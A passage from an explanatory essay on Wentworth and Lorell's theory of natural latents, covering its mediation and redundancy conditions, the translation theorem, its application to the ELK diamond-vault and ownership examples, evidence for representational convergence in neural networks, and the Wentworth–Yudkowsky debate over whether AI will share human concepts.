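Here H(Λ | X) is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing X, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about one toss of a fair coin. Both conditions have approximate versions that allow a small error.

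Suppose a box holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90 percent of the time and one that lands heads 10 percent of the time. Someone takes a coin and flips it ten times, and we call the first five flips X₁ and the last five X₂. If X₁ is mostly heads, X₂ probably will be too, but only because X₁ is evidence about the kind of coin. Someone who already knows the kind learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy nearly holds, because five flips reduce the uncertainty about the kind from 1 bit to about 0.04 bits on average. Four heads in five flips, for example, favour the first kind by 729 to 1.

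Other candidates fail at least one condition.

| Candidate for Λ | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of coin | holds | nearly holds |
| The full record of the first five flips | holds | fails |
| Whether the first flip was heads | fails | fails |
| The fact that there were ten flips | fails | holds |

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and takes the median of each batch, which shows whether heads or tails was more common. The two medians nearly always agree. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first, mostly because of coins that are close to fair.

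The exact probability of heads is harder to recover, since 1,000 flips determine it only to within about 0.03 either way. An earlier version of the theory used a looser, "stochastic" kind of natural latent, which covers more cases but gives weaker guarantees. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that wherever an approximate stochastic latent exists, a strict one exists too. A correction to the web version of *Natural Latents* reports a fatal flaw in the proof, so the question is still open.

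### The translation theorem

Two people can agree about data and still explain it differently. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice thinks a series of numbers came from rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variables he uses. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem makes three assumptions.

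1. Alice and Bob divide the data into the same X₁ and X₂.
2. They give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
3. The latent variables in each model satisfy mediation.

Under these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent variable also satisfies redundancy.

Redundancy is enough because Bob's latent variable accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Alice can work out her variable from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, so it is part of what they have in common, and Bob's variable must determine it. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, just as the record of the first five flips satisfied mediation in the table. Alice's variable is a function of Bob's in both cases only if she can recover it from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

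In the approximate theorem, the errors add. Carol's coin satisfies mediation exactly, so its probability of heads determines her median to within 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits.

If Alice's and Bob's variables are both natural latents, each determines the other. This removes rival realizers, at least for the variable as a whole. It also deals with many gerrymandered realizers, because any artificial variable that satisfies both conditions must contain the same information as the natural one. The lamp that de Blanc's agent could not sense fails redundancy, so the theorem does not cover its colour.

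The conditions can also show that no realizer exists, which de Blanc's method could not do. Suppose two yes-no sensors agree 75 percent of the time and every combination of readings sometimes occurs. No variable that changes from case to case can be recovered with certainty from each sensor alone, and a constant would not explain why the sensors tend to agree, so there is no exact natural latent.

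However, the theorem identifies information but does not determine how to divide it into variables. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are consecutive views of a vault, and both clearly show the lamp S and the diamond D, which do not change. The natural latent is then the pair (S, D). But if M is true exactly when S and D are equal, the pair (S, M) contains the same information and satisfies the same conditions. This freedom to choose variables let a researcher find M in a network that never compared S with D.

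Different data can settle the choice between D and M. If X₁ and X₂ are two readings of the scale, which depends only on the diamond, then D is a natural latent and M is not. *The Plan* suggests a similar way to divide an electronic circuit into separate wires and transistors, and says it works "to some extent".

This also means that whoever chooses the data can make an artificial variable natural. Suppose two programs each report whether a camera image has an even number of bright pixels, and X₁ and X₂ are their reports. Evenness then satisfies both conditions perfectly. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture X₁ and X₂ as separated in space or time, which makes such tricks harder, but their proof does not require it. A commenter on *Natural Latents The Concepts* raised a related worry about circularity. They preferred to start from an observation, as thermodynamics did with the observation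 that heat moves things, rather than start with "dogs are things" and work backwards.

### Do the models have to agree?

Suppose Alice believes that all ten flips come from one coin. Bob knows that, half the time, the person flipping draws a new coin from the box after the fifth flip, so the first and second coins are of different kinds in a quarter of all cases. Bob's model has separate variables for the two coins, and when their kinds differ, Alice's "the kind of coin" has no single counterpart in his model. The theorem does not apply, because Alice and Bob give different probabilities to the same flips.

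A commenter on Wentworth's post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) expects this to be the normal situation with a powerful AI. Such a system would predict the world much more accurately than people do, which the commenter thinks would require a very different ontology. The theorem allows some disagreement. A person and an AI could disagree about quantum experiments and still agree about what the scale will read. But they have to agree about X₁ and X₂, even in the approximate version, which allows errors only in mediation and redundancy.

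The theorem also sets no limit on how complicated the function from Bob's variables to Alice's may be. If Bob tracks quantum fields, the kind of coin may be a function of their state that nobody could write down. The complexity penalty in the ELK report had the same problem when the predictor represents the world as quantum fields.

### "Diamond" and "owned by"

Diamond, as a kind of material, comes close to meeting both conditions. Let X₁ and X₂ describe the atoms in two chips from opposite ends of a stone. We can tell from either chip whether the carbon atoms are in a diamond lattice. Once we know the lattice and the temperature, the small movements of the atoms in one chip barely help us predict those in the other.

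*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* reaches a similar conclusion about "this diamond", which it classes with perceptual concepts such as "table" and "dog". The essay argues that once an AI can reliably identify such things, further progress is unlikely to make its concepts of them more alien, and that alien concepts are much more likely in fundamental physics and mathematics.

But the vault's owner does not see atoms. If X₁ is the camera image and X₂ is the scale reading, the natural latent is whether both indicate a ten-gram diamond. Swapping in a glass copy of the right weight leaves this latent unchanged, so the latent is a mimic. More observations of the same sort would not solve the problem, because redundancy requires that a natural latent can be worked out from the data. If a theft leaves no trace in the video, whether it happened cannot be a natural latent of the video.

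The owner could instead let X₁ and X₂ be the atoms in two parts of the stone, which SmartVault's predictor might infer even when the camera shows a false picture. But then she and the predictor would have to assign the same probabilities to arrangements of atoms, and she assigns none. The theorem therefore does not provide the direct translator that Christiano and colleagues wanted for cases of tampering.

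People record a gem's ownership in many places, though it isn't visible in the stone. Suppose a register entry (X₁) names the right owner 95 percent of the time, and an insurer copies that name onto its policy (X₂). If the true owner explained all the agreement between them, both would be wrong in about 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of cases. They are actually both wrong in 5 percent, because the insurer copies the register's mistakes. So true ownership fails mediation, while "the name in the register" satisfies both conditions exactly.

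Court judgments and sales contracts would help separate legal ownership from the register entry, but a model needs a variable for ownership only if it has to predict documents like these. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* similarly argues that nobody would think to class certain pieces of wood as pawns without first having the game of chess. An AI that learned from human documents would have good reason to represent ownership, but one that learned only from the movements of stones might not.

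### Evidence that networks converge

Wentworth and Lorell think convergence is already common in practice. They note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and infer that babies must have found most of the likely meanings before hearing the words. They also cite the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, as described in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), images and text are both projections of one underlying reality, and networks approach a shared representation of it as they grow and improve.

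The usual test compares which items two networks treat as similar. Researchers might give 1,001 photographs to a vision network and a caption for each photograph to a language network. For each item, they list its ten nearest neighbours in each network, and the score is the average fraction of neighbours that the two lists share. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models matched vision models better, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether this score reflected strong alignment with some noise or mostly different representations.

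Later studies narrowed the claim. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that the link between capability and similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure, and that researchers disagree about what the networks are converging towards. Large networks can also get higher scores for reasons unrelated to convergence. If a researcher compares every pair of layers across two networks and reports the best match, two 12-layer networks give her 144 chances at a high score, while two 48-layer networks give her 2,304.

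*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for such effects and finds little evidence that networks converge in the overall structure of their representations. Agreement about neighbours remains, including between video and language models. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes the critics as finding that networks increasingly agree about which items are close together, but not in the same way about how far apart they are. For example, two networks might both place "wolf" nearer than "car" to "dog", but one puts them 1 and 10 units away and the other puts them 1 and 2 units away.

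The trend seems to continue in newer models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds it as long as the captions are clean and informative. Separately trained vision and language models can even match each other better than models trained together to match, but still much less closely than two vision models or two language models do.

This is moderate evidence that networks group everyday things in similar ways. It is weaker evidence for natural latents, because none of these scores tests for mediation or redundancy. Two networks could give every item the same neighbours and still both place a perfect picture of a diamond next to the real diamond. Most of the networks also learned from photographs and text that people chose to make, which could explain some of the convergence. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the hypothesis as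 largely untested for models that predict the effects of actions, such as SmartVault's predictor.

### Wentworth and Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that a powerful AI will share our concepts where it matters most. He has written that an AI's thoughts are not built from human concepts, and that even if we could read those thoughts, they would probably translate badly into our concepts. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* identifies this as Wentworth's main disagreement with him. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's view a 10 to 20 percent chance of being basically right. If it is, he thinks a 99 percent probability of catastrophe is reasonable, because nobody could reliably express a human goal or instruction in the AI's terms.

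In his reply to the post, Yudkowsky says he would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI, because electrons are part of the world it has to predict. He expects less overlap between human and AI concepts about possible actions, and much less in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the thinker itself works. His example is "easy to understand". An AI might have nothing like effort, and so no use for a category of things that take little effort. He also considers human values heavily reflective.

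Neither concept tested above is an obvious case of disagreement. Someone who once worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recalls that its co-founder, Yudkowsky, thought carbon atoms in diamond were a stable concept. When a reader asked for concepts that are not reflective, another offered "apple", "gluon" and "marriage". Ownership is a legal relation much like marriage. A comment on *The Plan* suggests harder cases, such as "love" and "humor", which may be natural only for minds built like ours.

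More than a year later, Wentworth answered that "easy for a human to understand" might still be a natural variable for predicting humans, though he was not confident of this. Mediation and redundancy show how it could be natural. If two readers rate the same set of explanations, their ratings will tend to agree, and a variable for how hard people find each explanation could account for the agreement. Representing that variable would then help an AI predict readers. Wentworth agrees with Yudkowsky that the AI would not use the variable in its own thinking as a person does, so it would match the human concept in its world role but not in its computational role.

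That makes the gap between them smaller than the original post suggests. A researcher who only wants to read human concepts from a model may need only the predictive variable. To give the AI a goal, she would also have to make it act on that variable. Yudkowsky suspects that more of the disagreement is about whether machine learning can do this reliably. Wentworth replied that he does not expect ordinary training to do it either, and that he is hoping for other methods to work.

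### Building a shared ontology

*Constituting What Counts*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, rejects the idea that we should wait for an AI to learn the right ontology. It draws on the philosophers Edmund Husserl, Martin Heidegger and Hubert Dreyfus to argue that people and AI systems each build a picture of the world from their own situation. These pictures don't automatically match, so people have to build a way to connect them.

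The paper proposes that people decide which lasting things exist, such as a diamond or a vault, and that the machine infer the events and processes that involve them, such as a theft. This division is meant to keep the machine's reasoning answerable to what people care about. The paper does not claim that machines cannot identify objects.

This suits ownership well, because people decide by their own rules who owns a stone. It is harder to apply to the diamond. The owner can declare that the stone on the plinth is the one that matters, which gives the machine an anchored example, but her declaration does not create a variable that distinguishes the stone from a glass copy. Wentworth and Lorell's approach also leaves some work to people. They suggest that people and AI systems could communicate using words for natural latents, but someone would still have to work out which words refer to which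 latents, and over which parts of the world.
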